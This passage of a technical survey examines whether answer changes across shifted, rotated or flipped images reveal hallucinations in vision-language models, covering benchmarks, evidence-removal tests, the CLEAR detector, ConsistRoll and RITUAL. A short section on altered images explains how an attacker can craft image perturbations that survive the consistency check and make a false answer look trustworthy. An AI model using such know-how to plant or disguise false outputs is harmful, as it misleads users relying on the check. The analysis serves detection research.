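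The 71 percent may not cover all 27 picture changes. According to the study's other figures for the same model and dataset, at least one of these changes affected 36 percent of images, which leaves 64 percent stable. The study also gives the share of answers that are stable under changes of both picture and wording as about 50 percent in one place and 55 percent in another. Leaving out the printed text, which alone affected 25 percent of images, could explain both gaps. The rates would then describe only geometric changes, which suits the purpose here. If the stable share were 64 percent with the same accuracy, $h$ would be 0.64 and $f$ 0.28.

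### What the rates leave open

Not all wrong answers are hallucinations, and NaturalBench's paired images make it a poor source of errors that come from a language prior alone. The 60 percent figure is therefore probably too high for hallucinations of that kind.

Not all correct answers are grounded, either. With two options, a model that guesses is right half the time, and its correct guesses should change across views as often as its wrong ones. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 213 errors were random guesses. There would then be another 213 guesses among the correct answers, and 60 percent of them, or 128, would change. That would leave only 34 changes among the other 574 correct answers, a rate of 6 percent, compared with 21 percent for all correct answers.

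The truth is probably somewhere between these two rates, because some errors are firm rather than guesses. So premise 2 may hold better for answers the model takes from the image than the false-alarm rate suggests. This helps the user little, because they can't tell a lucky guess from a grounded answer and get the flag in both cases. With all three kinds of change, 39 percent of the grounded answers are still flagged under the same assumption.

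The rates also depend on using many copies. Wani and colleagues ran nearly the same changes on newer models and counted how many correct answers became wrong and how many wrong ones became correct. These counts and the overall rate of change give approximate single-copy values of $h$ and $f$ for Qwen3-VL-2B, which answered 61.7 percent of the SeedBench questions correctly.

| One altered copy | Wrong answers that change ($h$) | Correct answers that change ($f$) | Changes that affect correct answers |
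|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of up to 16 pixels | 10% | 4% | 40% |
| Shrinking to nine tenths | 14% | 4% | 34% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 17% | 9% | 46% |

A check with one shifted copy of the image rarely flags correct answers, but it misses nine errors out of ten. Rotation catches more errors and also more than doubles the false alarms. In every row, wrong answers are only about two to three times as likely to change as correct ones. Part of that difference comes from the four-choice format, since a wrong answer can change to another wrong answer or to the right one.

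### Stability and confidence

A model's confidence is the probability it gives its answer. In the NaturalBench results, stability under picture changes correlated with confidence at 0.76, while stability under rewording correlated at only 0.28. The probability from one ordinary run therefore already contains much of the information that the altered copies provide. Anyone with access to that probability should check it before running the model 27 more times.

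The two kinds of stability are also related, possibly only because both depend on confidence. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity narrows down another. When they held confidence fixed, 27.6 percent of the mutual information between the two remained, so confidence explains most of the link but not all of it. The butterfly example is consistent with the unexplained part, because the probability swung widely between neighbouring shifts and a single confident reading would not have revealed this.

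The relationship may be weaker when models reason at length before answering. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made slight changes to images, such as in exposure, and looked at the gap between the two most likely next tokens in the run on the unchanged image. The chance that the answer later changed stayed between 0.48 and 0.60, whether this gap was small or large. However, the gap measures certainty about each next word, which differs from confidence in a one-word answer.

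### Hard questions are unstable for several models

An image that is unstable for one model tends to be unstable for others. The correlations are weak, but they were strong enough to be useful. For which NaturalBench answers were stable, they ranged from 0.11, between LLaVA-1.5 and each of the two Qwen models, to 0.35, between the two Qwen models.

Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would answer a question correctly, using only records of which kinds of change had altered the open models' answers. The classifier picked out 40 percent of Gemini's correct answers, and 92 percent of the answers it picked were correct. When they used Gemini's own confidence instead, they could pick out only 21 percent at the same precision.

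Gemini answers 82 percent of these questions correctly. Out of 1,000 answers, the classifier would accept about 357, including 28 or 29 wrong ones. It would leave the other 643 undecided, though 492 of them are correct. The classifier might still help a company that wants to send only doubtful cases to a person. But training it required questions with known answers, which the simple check doesn't need, and the classifier hasn't been tested on other kinds of questions.

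If small models' instability predicts a large model's errors, some of that instability must come from the question or image, which may be blurry, crowded or ambiguous. A flag for a changed answer is then partly a sign of difficulty. A model can base its answer on a difficult image, answer correctly, and still be flagged.

### Why small shifts change answers

A convolutional network, the older type of image model, applies the same small filters at every position, so shifting the image mostly just shifts the result. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* that vision transformers don't have this property built in. In these models, even a two-pixel shift changes nearly every patch.

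Cutting an image into a coarse grid also causes aliasing, in which detail too fine for the grid shows up as a false coarser pattern. The ripples on a striped shirt on television are an example. The pattern depends on where the grid falls, so a shift of a few pixels can change it.

Wani and colleagues describe the image as a sum of waves, from slow ones that carry broad shapes to fast ones that carry edges and texture. Each wave has a strength and a phase, which is its position. A wrap-around shift changes only the phases. Adding noise to the slow waves changed answers about as often as adding it to the fast ones. When they removed bands of waves step by step, the model's preference for its answer weakened gradually. They conclude that the answer depends on how coarse and fine detail line up, and that shifts and rotations disturb this alignment once the image is resized and cut. The explanation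 is plausible, but the experiments don't show which part of the model causes the change.

The language model can then turn a small difference into a different answer. In an example from Jung and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B generated the same text about two nearly identical images of a robot until it produced "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other. Both continuations made sense, but they led to different predictions about the robot's next action. Most splits occurred where the model was uncertain about the next token. The two most likely tokens were less than 0.3 apart in probability at 93.0 percent of the splits, compared with 11.7 percent of other positions. A long explanation has more of these uncertain positions than a "yes" or "no" answer.

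### Why rotations are harder

Most photographs that models train on are upright. Rosenfeld and colleagues and *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) both suggest this as one reason models have trouble with rotations. *RotBench* tests whether a model can tell if an image has been turned counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The table gives the accuracy on 50 images, where guessing would score 0.25.

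| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Models recognise upright images but confuse 90° clockwise and counter-clockwise rotations. When GPT-4o had to choose between the two for 600 images, half of them rotated clockwise, it answered "counter-clockwise" for 507. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the wrong orientation for nearly every upside-down image.

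Training on rotated images only partly helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,000 photographs, and its accuracy on upside-down images rose to about 0.8. But as training went on, accuracy at 90 degrees rose when accuracy at 270 degrees fell, and vice versa. By contrast, *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Gemma-3 on rotated images fully corrected its failures.

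The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. The second study tested invariance, meaning whether descriptions of a person and scene stayed the same. *RotBench* requires a model to detect the rotation, and a model that ignored orientation could still give stable descriptions. A low *RotBench* score therefore doesn't measure how often answers change. It matters most for questions about position, where a model has to detect that the image is sideways before it can correct for it.

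Qiu and colleagues tested both abilities on pairs of images, in which one image was often a rotated version of the other. They first gave four image encoders original and rotated characters, and found that the encoders' outputs for the two became less similar as the angle of rotation grew. This was true even for the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although its output changed less than that of some others. The language model therefore receives different input after a rotation but has to reach the same answer.

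All six models named the main object in every pair of photos, but they differed in how well they could judge whether rotating the first photo could give the second. GPT-5.2 was right 99.5 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right only 59.4 percent of the time, and Qwen3-VL-8B, at 50.3 percent, did no better than guessing. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare, GPT-5.2 fell to 75.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.9 percent.

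This suggests that the check is safer for questions about what an object is than about how it is placed, and safer for photographs than for sketches or symbols. However, the naming result is weaker than it looks, because the model was given the upright and rotated images together and could have named the object from the upright one alone. In the hallucination check, the model gets only one image at a time.

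### Reading a rotated image and predicting it

People can often work out the text on an upside-down sign without turning it. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do the same. Their test set, ROTOUTBENCH, includes 342 pairs of images that show short strings of characters before and after a half turn. They used only characters that are still readable upside down, such as 6, which becomes 9.

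Seven of the nine open models read at least 89 percent of the strings correctly both in the original position and after a half turn. But when the models saw only the original and had to predict what it would read after a half turn, the best of the nine, MiniCPM-V-4.5, got 21 strings right (6.14 percent). Qwen2.5-VL-3B read 99.4 percent of the strings correctly in both positions but predicted only one correctly (0.3 percent).

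These models evidently read each view afresh rather than working out the rotation between them, so their answers are consistent only if both readings succeed. This fits with premise 2 failing in places that look random, where one view is harder to read than the other.

The evidence is indirect because the failure isn't purely visual. The models also had trouble predicting the rotated version when Wang and colleagues gave them the strings as text instead of images. Qwen3.5-VL-9B's internal state before it answered came close to its state when it reads the rotated image, but its answer still leaned towards the original string.

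ROTOUTBENCH also has 68 pairs of pictures whose meaning can change after a half turn. On these pairs, the models had more trouble with the rotated view even when they were shown it. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, recognised 72 percent of the originals and 59 percent of the rotated pictures. Some of that gap may arise because the second meaning of such a picture can be less obvious than the first.

### Tests of newer models

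The 2026 tests of leading commercial models mostly change the image's exposure or add noise. They don't measure how often these models change a correct answer after a mirror flip, a shift or a rotation.

Jung and colleagues made 15 random versions of each image, each slightly brighter or darker than the original, by about half a photographic stop. The questions were multi-step physics problems with diagrams and scenes from M3CoT, a set of reasoning questions.

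| Model | Accuracy on original images | Questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

The better models changed their answers much less often, but they also made too few errors to account for all the changes, so some correct answers must have changed. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 8.2 percent of the questions wrongly. Even if all of those answers changed, another 13.5 percent of the questions had a correct answer that changed. At least 62 percent of the flags would then be false alarms, and $f$ would be at least 0.15. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives minimums of 29 percent and 0.03.

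Some of these changes may be due to random variation rather than exposure. The open models gave exactly repeatable answers, but commercial models don't always offer deterministic settings, and the study used those settings only where they were available. For commercial models, the minimum therefore applies to the check as a user would run it, not to the effect of exposure alone.

Difficulty again partly explains these changes. Qwen3-VL-8B also changed its answer on 31 of the 41 questions where GPT-5.5 did. If the two models' changes were unrelated, the overlap would be about 20 questions.

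*Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports models' accuracy on spatial questions as image noise increases. Claude Opus 5 fell from 62.4 percent on the clean images to 56.2 percent on the noisiest, so at least about a tenth of its correct answers must have become wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol lost about one point, and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.1 points.

Accuracy can stay steady even when many answers change. When Wani and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-2B, shifting the images made 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers correct. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, while about 6 percent of the answers changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash may have kept nearly all its answers, or changed many in both directions.

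*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in November with blur, noise and crops. It measured whether a reply follows the image or the usual expectation when the two conflict. In the crop test, replies followed the expectation on only two to four images per model, too few to tell whether cropping to the object restores the answer that the image supports.

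## Hallucinations that stay the same across views

The check's third premise is that a model will tend not to repeat a hallucinated answer on a transformed copy. This fails completely for a model that ignores the image:

1. The model's answer depends only on the question.
2. The question is the same for every view.
3. The answer is therefore the same for every view, whether it is right or wrong.
4. The check flags only answers that change, so it flags nothing.

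For such a model, $h$ and $f$ are both zero, so the check raises no false alarms but misses all the model's hallucinations. With random sampling on, the model's answers can vary, but no more across views than when the same question is repeated on the original image.

At least one such model exists, from *MIRAGE*, a 2026 study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues that is unrelated to the spatial test set of the same name mentioned earlier. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It also wrote explanations that read as if it had seen an X-ray. Because the model takes only text, mirroring or shifting the X-rays could not change any of its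 answers.

Ordinary training does little to discourage this when the question already predicts the answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores the image. The difference between their training losses is

$$\mathcal{L}_\text{text} - \mathcal{L}^* = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

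which is the information that the image $V$ adds about the answer $A$ to someone who already knows the question $Q$. Suppose that 95 percent of the bananas in the training questions are yellow, the rest are green, and the photograph always settles the matter. Ignoring the photograph then costs 0.20 nats per question, compared with 0.69 if both colours were equally common. The small cost doesn't mean that training ends with a model that ignores the image, only that the loss barely separates the two.

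### How close real models come

Four leading commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy when given no images, averaged over the six benchmarks in *MIRAGE*. This figure includes lucky guesses. On the four-option questions of MMMU-Pro, for example, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0 percent with images and 47.9 percent without, so it kept 63 percent of its accuracy. Guessing alone would score 25 percent, so GPT-5.1 kept only 45 percent of its lead over guessing. A model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one, and *MIRAGE* doesn't claim otherwise.

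Questions that can't be answered without seeing the image are a better test. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) pairs two versions of a scene that differ in one fact, and gives credit only if the model answers correctly about both. Every model scored zero when the images were removed. When the images were included, a 7-billion-parameter model got 99.3 percent of the pairs right for tables and 76.8 percent for the coordinates of a named point.

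NaturalBench allows a similar estimate, because a model that ignores the two photographs paired with a question gives the same answer for both and gets exactly one wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 21.3 percent of its answers wrong, so it ignored the photographs on at most 42.6 percent of the questions. The real share is probably much lower, because misreading the photographs also causes errors.

These models are therefore far from the limiting case overall, but the check judges one answer at a time, and about 40 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers on NaturalBench stayed the same through every change to the picture. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, found that hallucinations also often persisted when the picture stayed the same and only the question changed. They collected objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B had hallucinated in captions, then asked each model separately whether the object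 was there. The models said yes for 38 to 56 percent of these objects, with probabilities that overlapped those for real objects.

Comparing answers across views does not use the models' internal activations, which distinguished confidently repeated hallucinations from real objects better than the answers did. A simple linear detector using the activations ranked 68 to 82 percent of these hallucinations among the riskiest 35 percent of objects, compared with 17 to 29 percent of the real objects that the models also confirmed.

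### Language hallucination and visual illusion

HallusionBench was an early attempt to separate errors caused by prior knowledge from errors in reading the image. Guan and colleagues wrote 1,129 yes/no questions about 346 images, 181 of which they edited by hand, and arranged the questions in control pairs. If a question needs an image, such as whether two orange circles are the same size, the pair consists of an original image and an edited one. If a model could answer a question from memory, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, the first half of the pair has no image.

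A decision tree then classifies each failure. If the model answers the first half correctly and repeats that answer for an edited image that contradicts it, the failure counts as language hallucination. For example, one edited map had Delaware and Arizona swapped, and GPT-4V still placed Delaware farthest north. If the answer changes but is wrong, the failure counts as visual illusion.

By this method, 22 percent of GPT-4V's failures were language hallucinations, 46 percent were visual illusions, and 32 percent were mixed or uncertain. The figures for LLaVA-1.5-13B were 26, 51 and 23 percent. Both sets of figures probably understate the influence of language priors, because on questions that need an image, the tree counts every wrong answer about the original image as a visual illusion, without testing whether prior knowledge caused it. GPT-4V's accuracy fell from 79.6 percent on the easy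 questions to 38.4 percent on the edited images, slightly below the study's random baseline of 39.1 percent.

*Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) still uses this distinction, under the names "language induced" and "visual induced". Both kinds of error can stay the same across views, but for different reasons.

### Where stable errors come from

**Language priors and co-occurring objects.** GPT-4V's answer about Delaware came from what it had learned in training, so mirroring the map would hardly change it. Other errors come from the scene. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) lists frequent co-occurrence of objects as one of three main factors in object hallucination. If a model reports a fridge because it recognises a kitchen, mirroring the image won't help, because the image still shows a kitchen.

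*Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested how much such answers depend on the object itself. The researchers replaced the object being asked about with a different one and asked whether the original was there. The correct answer was always "no", but LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" 63 percent of the time, Gemma-3-12B 50 percent and InternVL3-8B 37 percent. In the Qwen3-VL family, the rate rose with size, from 27 percent at 4 billion parameters to 35 percent at 32 billion. The models may have confused similar objects in some cases, but the rates are too high for the models to be checking the object reliably.

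Inside the models, the two influences seem partly separate. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another to find which ones change the answer. On POPE's questions about objects that usually appear with those in the image, it found one pathway for visual grounding and another for hallucination in all five models tested. Errors about such objects are not always stable, since small shifts and rotations in the tests by Wani and colleagues pushed some false "yes" answers towards "no".

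**Details that the encoder loses.** *From Pixels to Tokens* (2024) proposed that the image encoder may fail to capture critical details, in which case the language model never receives them. Suppose the letters on a sign are 9 pixels high in a photograph 1,008 pixels wide. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks the photograph to 336 pixels wide, which makes the letters 3 pixels high, and flipping or shifting the image leaves them that size. Enlarging a crop is the only common transformation that could make them readable.

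It is less certain that lost details produce stable errors. *AutoHallusion* found that GPT-4V-Turbo contradicted itself more often about small objects than about large ones, although the paper varied the questions rather than the view. Perhaps a model's answers vary when a detail is barely visible, but it makes the same guess every time when the detail has disappeared completely.

A model may misread an optical illusion the same way in every view, since the mirror image of an illusion is the same illusion. GPT-4V could name the famous illusions in HallusionBench, but often gave the textbook answer about edited versions in which the circles or lines actually differed. LLaVA-1.5 did badly on both versions. Both models also failed to recognise parallel lines and regular triangles. Guan and colleagues didn't test whether these misreadings persist after a transformation. Some probably don't, since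 GPT-4V's answers about one chart changed completely after they rotated it.

**False premises in the question.** "What colour is the cat's collar?" implies that there is a cat. Because this premise is in the text, transforming the image doesn't remove it. Ahmed and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B what bright white structures formed an X, but gave it a different medical image from the one the question was about. It replied that they were probably vertebral bodies of the spine.

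The check may still catch such a model if it invents a red collar in one view and a blue one in another, but not if it says "red" each time. Asking whether there is a cat at all would be a more direct test. *UHP Detection* notes that some cases look robust when the image changes but fail under logically equivalent questions.

### Taking the evidence away

Removing the image tests whether an answer depends on visual evidence, which the transformation check cannot test. A grounded answer should stay the same when the image is harmlessly altered but change when the evidence is removed. Recent studies have removed the evidence in several ways, and the results depend heavily on the method.

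The simplest way to test whether a model's answer depends on the image is to send the question without it. *MIRAGE* did this with 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the missing images more than 60 percent of the time on average. With extra instructions like those benchmarks commonly use, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. When GPT-5.1 was told that the image was missing and instructed to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. Telling a model that the image is missing may therefore lead a test to underestimate how much the model can answer from text alone.

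These invented answers were not always stable. For each of several types of medical image, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times without supplying the image. It gave many different diagnoses, including heart attacks and melanoma. Resampling would expose answers that vary like this, even though they don't depend on an image.

Letting a model answer "unknown" doesn't always help. In *Seeing without Looking*, six of the seven models given this option never chose it when there was no image, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11 percent of the time. But with heavy noise over the image, the largest Qwen3 model chose it 81 percent of the time and Gemma-12B 78 percent. For at least these two models, noise was a clearer sign of missing evidence than having no image.

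Ahmed and colleagues tested models with a black image and two kinds of wrong image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the image supported the question in 74 percent of cases with the black image, 38 percent with a wrong image from the same domain, and 24 percent with one from a different domain. Across all three conditions, the rates for the ten models tested ranged from 45 to 88 percent. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate fell from 45 percent at 7 billion parameters to 28 percent at 72 billion. The true rates are probably lower, because the AI judge that labelled the replies was stricter than human annotators.

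Their training experiments fit the argument about the loss. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the right images raised the rate from 45 to 96 percent. Adding blank and wrong images, with a refusal as the correct reply, lowered it to 6 percent, but the model also refused 22 percent of the questions with valid images. Training instead on false premises about valid images left the rate at 74 percent.

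*Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (2026) points out that a random replacement image still provides evidence, because the absence of an object can make a statement false. If a model says there is a bottle in a kitchen and then says there is none in a random street scene, the second answer may be correct for the street. The change in answer shows that the model responds to images, but not that it saw a bottle in the kitchen.

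Medical studies use closer comparisons. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) includes a similar-looking image with a different correct answer and an image cut into 32-pixel squares and rearranged. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) swaps images between questions and counts how often the right image turns a wrong answer into a correct one, and how often it turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

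### Combining the two tests

Together, the two tests have four possible outcomes:

| Answer after a harmless change | Answer after loss of the evidence | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | The answer depends on the image and is stable, as a grounded answer should be. A guess from the scene can look the same. |
| Same | Same | The answer probably comes from the question or a language prior. It may still be correct. |
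| Different | Different | The model uses the image but reads it unreliably, or it is guessing. |
| Different | Same | The prior favours the original answer and the transformation disturbed it, or the answer varies by chance. |

The second row includes correct and even grounded answers. A model may use a photograph of a yellow banana to answer "yellow", yet give the same answer without the photograph. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats the comparison with and without the image as a behavioural proxy, because the output alone can't show whether the model used the image.

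Yes/no questions need particular care. On POPE's hardest questions, the models tested by Wani and colleagues answered "no" to almost everything when the picture was blank, so almost every "yes" about a real picture changes when the image is removed. A false "yes" that also survives a mirror flip therefore falls in the first row and looks grounded, while a correct "no" falls in the second row and looks like a guess.

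Probabilities help with the second problem. *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* measures how strongly the model prefers one answer,

$$m = \ln p(\text{no}) - \ln p(\text{yes}),$$

and compares the value for the original image with the value for a blank one. Suppose the probability of "no" is 0.80 for a blank image and 0.99 for the photograph, with "yes" taking the rest. The answer is the same, but $m$ rises from 1.4 to 4.6, so the photograph added support for it.

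A false "yes" based on the surroundings calls for a more selective test that removes the part of the image where the object would be and keeps the rest. The table shows how each test should affect a false answer from each source. These effects are predicted from the reasoning above, not measured.

| Source of the error | Mirror flip | Blank image | Object's area removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge alone | Same | Same | Same |
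| Usual companions | Same | Often changes | Same |
| Detail lost in encoding | Same | Depends on the prior | Same |
| Optical illusion | Same | Often changes | Often changes |
| False premise | Same, though details may vary | Often the same | Same |

All three tests miss errors caused by optical illusions because the model uses the relevant part of the image. Removing evidence can show whether an answer depends on the image, but not whether the model interpreted the image correctly.

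### Testing one phrase at a time

*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) applies selective removal to medical reports. It defines a visually irrelevant hallucination as a clinical statement that can be checked against the image but has no meaningful relation to the evidence in it. Despite the name, the definition includes statements that the image contradicts. It excludes findings missing from the report.

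Their detector, CLEAR, works as follows:

1. Software splits the model's report or answer into single clinical phrases.
2. For each phrase, a second model, MAIRA-2, proposes the part of the image that the phrase refers to. If it finds none, CLEAR uses the whole image.
3. CLEAR blurs that part and asks the original model the same question again.
4. It measures how well the phrase survives in the new response, and how much the blur reduces the match between the phrase and the image according to a separate image–text model.
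5. A small learned estimator combines these measurements into a risk score.

The survival of phrase $c$ is its similarity to the closest phrase in the new response $R'$:

$$p = \max_{c' \in R'} \text{sim}(c, c').$$

If a model still reports fluid in the left lung after CLEAR has blurred the left lung, the phrase probably didn't depend on that area.

The study compared CLEAR with VASE, which contrasts answers about clean and distorted images. It tested both methods on four models (MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med, Lingshu-7B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model) and four datasets. CLEAR had the higher AUC in 14 of the 16 model-dataset combinations and averaged 0.738, against 0.705 for VASE. The largest gain, from 0.652 to 0.750, was for Lingshu on chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR.

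The ablation suggests that the new answers after blurring don't cause this lead. The table shows average AUCs for the two kinds of task. VASE's averages were calculated from the study's individual results.

| Method | Reports | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| VASE | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| CLEAR, changes in the response only | 0.709 | 0.680 |
| CLEAR, changes in the image–text match only | 0.655 | 0.652 |
| CLEAR, both | 0.720 | 0.709 |
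| CLEAR, both, plus each measurement's rank among all phrases | 0.751 | 0.726 |

On their own, changes in the response did no better than VASE on reports and worse on questions. Most of CLEAR's lead over VASE came from adding each measurement's rank, which makes measurements comparable across models and datasets. The comparison is also uneven because only CLEAR has a learned estimator.

The strength of the blur made little difference. For MedGemma on MIMIC-CXR, the AUC stayed between 0.796 and 0.798 for blur radii from 5 to 20. Zou and colleagues interpret this as robustness. But if the score depended mainly on the loss of evidence, a much stronger blur should change the AUC more, unless the weakest blur already hides the findings.

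Negative and normal findings are hard for this approach to check. Such phrases made up 80 percent of CLEAR's false alarms and 87 percent of its missed hallucinations. "No pleural effusion" refers to something absent, so blurring the lung removes nothing that the phrase describes, and the model can repeat it whether it is true or false. X-ray reports are full of such phrases, which may explain part of those high shares, but the study doesn't give their overall frequency.

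The labels probably make all the detectors look better than they are. Two language models compared each phrase with the reference answer, and the study kept only phrases they agreed on, which would tend to exclude ambiguous ones. A separate test used 100 true phrases and 100 false versions with one small change, such as "left" for "right", and two clinicians reviewed the labels. CLEAR's AUC was 0.801 on phrases from reports and 0.821 on phrases from questions, compared with 0.767 and 0.790 for RadFlag. This test did not include VASE.

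### Images altered on purpose

Some false answers result from an attack. *DeepSeek on a Trip* (Islam, Jacob Chacko and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can alter an image so that a model describes things that are not in it, while the image still looks much the same to a person.

Such alterations can depend on the precise arrangement of pixels, so random transformations may disturb them. The mirror-flip test by Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich detected altered images very well, but it was a test of image classifiers, and extending the result to vision-language models is an inference.

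An attacker who expects the check can look for an image alteration that still works after the usual transformations. The model would then give the same false answer for every view, and the answer would pass. Choosing the transformation at random makes this harder, but only a limited number of transformations leave the correct answer unchanged, and the attacker can prepare for those. If the attack succeeds, the check does some harm, because it makes the planted answer look more trustworthy.

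### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer across views. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, June 2026), from a separate team to the one behind CLEAR, presents ConsistRoll, a method that does this with reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, a program checks the answers against the correct one, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely.

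ConsistRoll takes two answers about the original image and two about a rotated copy, and pairs them. Each answer in a pair receives

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{both correct and in agreement}],$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ by default. If both answers are correct, each gets 1.5. If only one is correct, it gets 1 and the other gets nothing. Two identical wrong answers get nothing. Since two correct answers to the same question also agree, the bonus in effect rewards being right twice. To keep rotation from changing the correct answer, the method gives no bonus on questions with words such as "left", "top" or "clockwise", which leaves about 7,000 of the 8,082 training questions.

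The ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B separates the bonus from the mere use of rotated copies:

| Training | Overall benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 54.91 |
| Rotated copies, no bonus | 55.35 |
| Bonus for any agreement, right or wrong | 55.22 |
| Bonus only if both answers are correct | 57.45 |

Adding the bonus for correct pairs gained 2.1 points over rotated copies alone, but this was the best of six values of $\lambda$. The other five gained between 0.6 and 1.0 points, which is probably closer to what a new user should expect. On HallusionBench the default setting averaged 47.26, only 0.33 more than rotated copies without a bonus. The three HallusionBench scores for the agreement-only version are identical to those of the full method, which looks like a copying error, so they can't show whether rewarding agreement alone affects hallucination.

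Stability did improve on 754 geometry questions. Rotating the image turned 65 correct answers wrong after ordinary reinforcement learning of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but only 43 after ConsistRoll. The number of wrong answers that became correct fell only from 55 to 51. This helps the hallucination check, because false alarms fell by a third while most of the useful warnings remained. The counts leave out wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers, and the study doesn't report how many wrong answers were the same on both views, so it is unknown whether the remaining errors became more stable.

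Rewarding agreement alone would be riskier. Zou, Deng and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the same answer earns the full reward for agreement even if it is never correct. Training could plausibly push a real model in this direction and make its errors stable, though this is an inference that their experiments don't test. The two views share the same question but have different images, so a model can give matching answers more often by relying more on the question. This would make its hallucinations more stable as well as its correct answers. The danger is greatest when developers train on images without known answers, because agreement may be the only reward they can calculate.

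## Combining answers across views to correct them

To correct an answer, a program has to detect that two views give different answers and then choose between them. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, 128 wrong answers and 162 correct ones, out of 1,000, changed on at least one altered copy of the image. Each question had two possible answers, so at least one view gave the right answer in all 290 cases. Picking the right view every time would raise the model's accuracy from 78.7 to 91.5 percent, but always taking the changed answer would lower it to 75.3 percent. A majority vote would rarely change the answer, because on the unstable images only about five of the 27 copies gave a different answer from the original.

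### How RITUAL adds a second view

RITUAL, the method that Woo and colleagues used in the pizza example, doesn't try to find out which view is right. It mixes two views while the model is writing:

1. Software picks one of six transformations at random: a horizontal flip, a vertical flip, a rotation, a crop, blur or colour jitter.
2. The model computes the probabilities for the next token twice, once with the original image and once with the copy. Both runs receive the same question and the same text written so far.
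3. The program removes every token whose probability on the original is less than a tenth of that of the most likely token.
4. It adds the two probabilities of each remaining token, giving the copy three times the weight of the original.
5. It draws the next token from the result, appends it to both runs and returns to step 2.

In symbols,

$$p(y_t) \propto p(y_t \mid V, Q, y_{<t}) + \alpha\, p(y_t \mid V', Q, y_{<t}),$$

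where $V'$ stands for the visual tokens of the copy and $\alpha = 3$. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on the original and 0.30 on the copy. The combined probability is

$$\frac{0.55 + 3 \times 0.30}{1 + 3} = 0.36,$$

so "no" is now the more likely answer.

With these weights, the copy usually determines the answer. Even if the model gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent on the original, the combined figure falls below 50 percent when the model gives "yes" less than 37 percent on the copy. On a yes/no question, however, step 3 removes any answer with a probability below about 9 percent on the original. If the model is 95 percent sure that it sees a bottle in the original photograph, step 3 removes "no", and no copy can restore it. RITUAL can therefore correct only hallucinations about which the model already had some doubt.

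The method has another limit with longer answers. Both runs continue from the same text, so once the word "bottle" is in a caption, the run with the copy also has to continue from it.

### Adding a view or subtracting it

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), a method from 2023, also runs the model on a second version of the image, but it subtracts the result. The second version is so noisy that the model should have little to go on except its language prior. VCD works with logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities:

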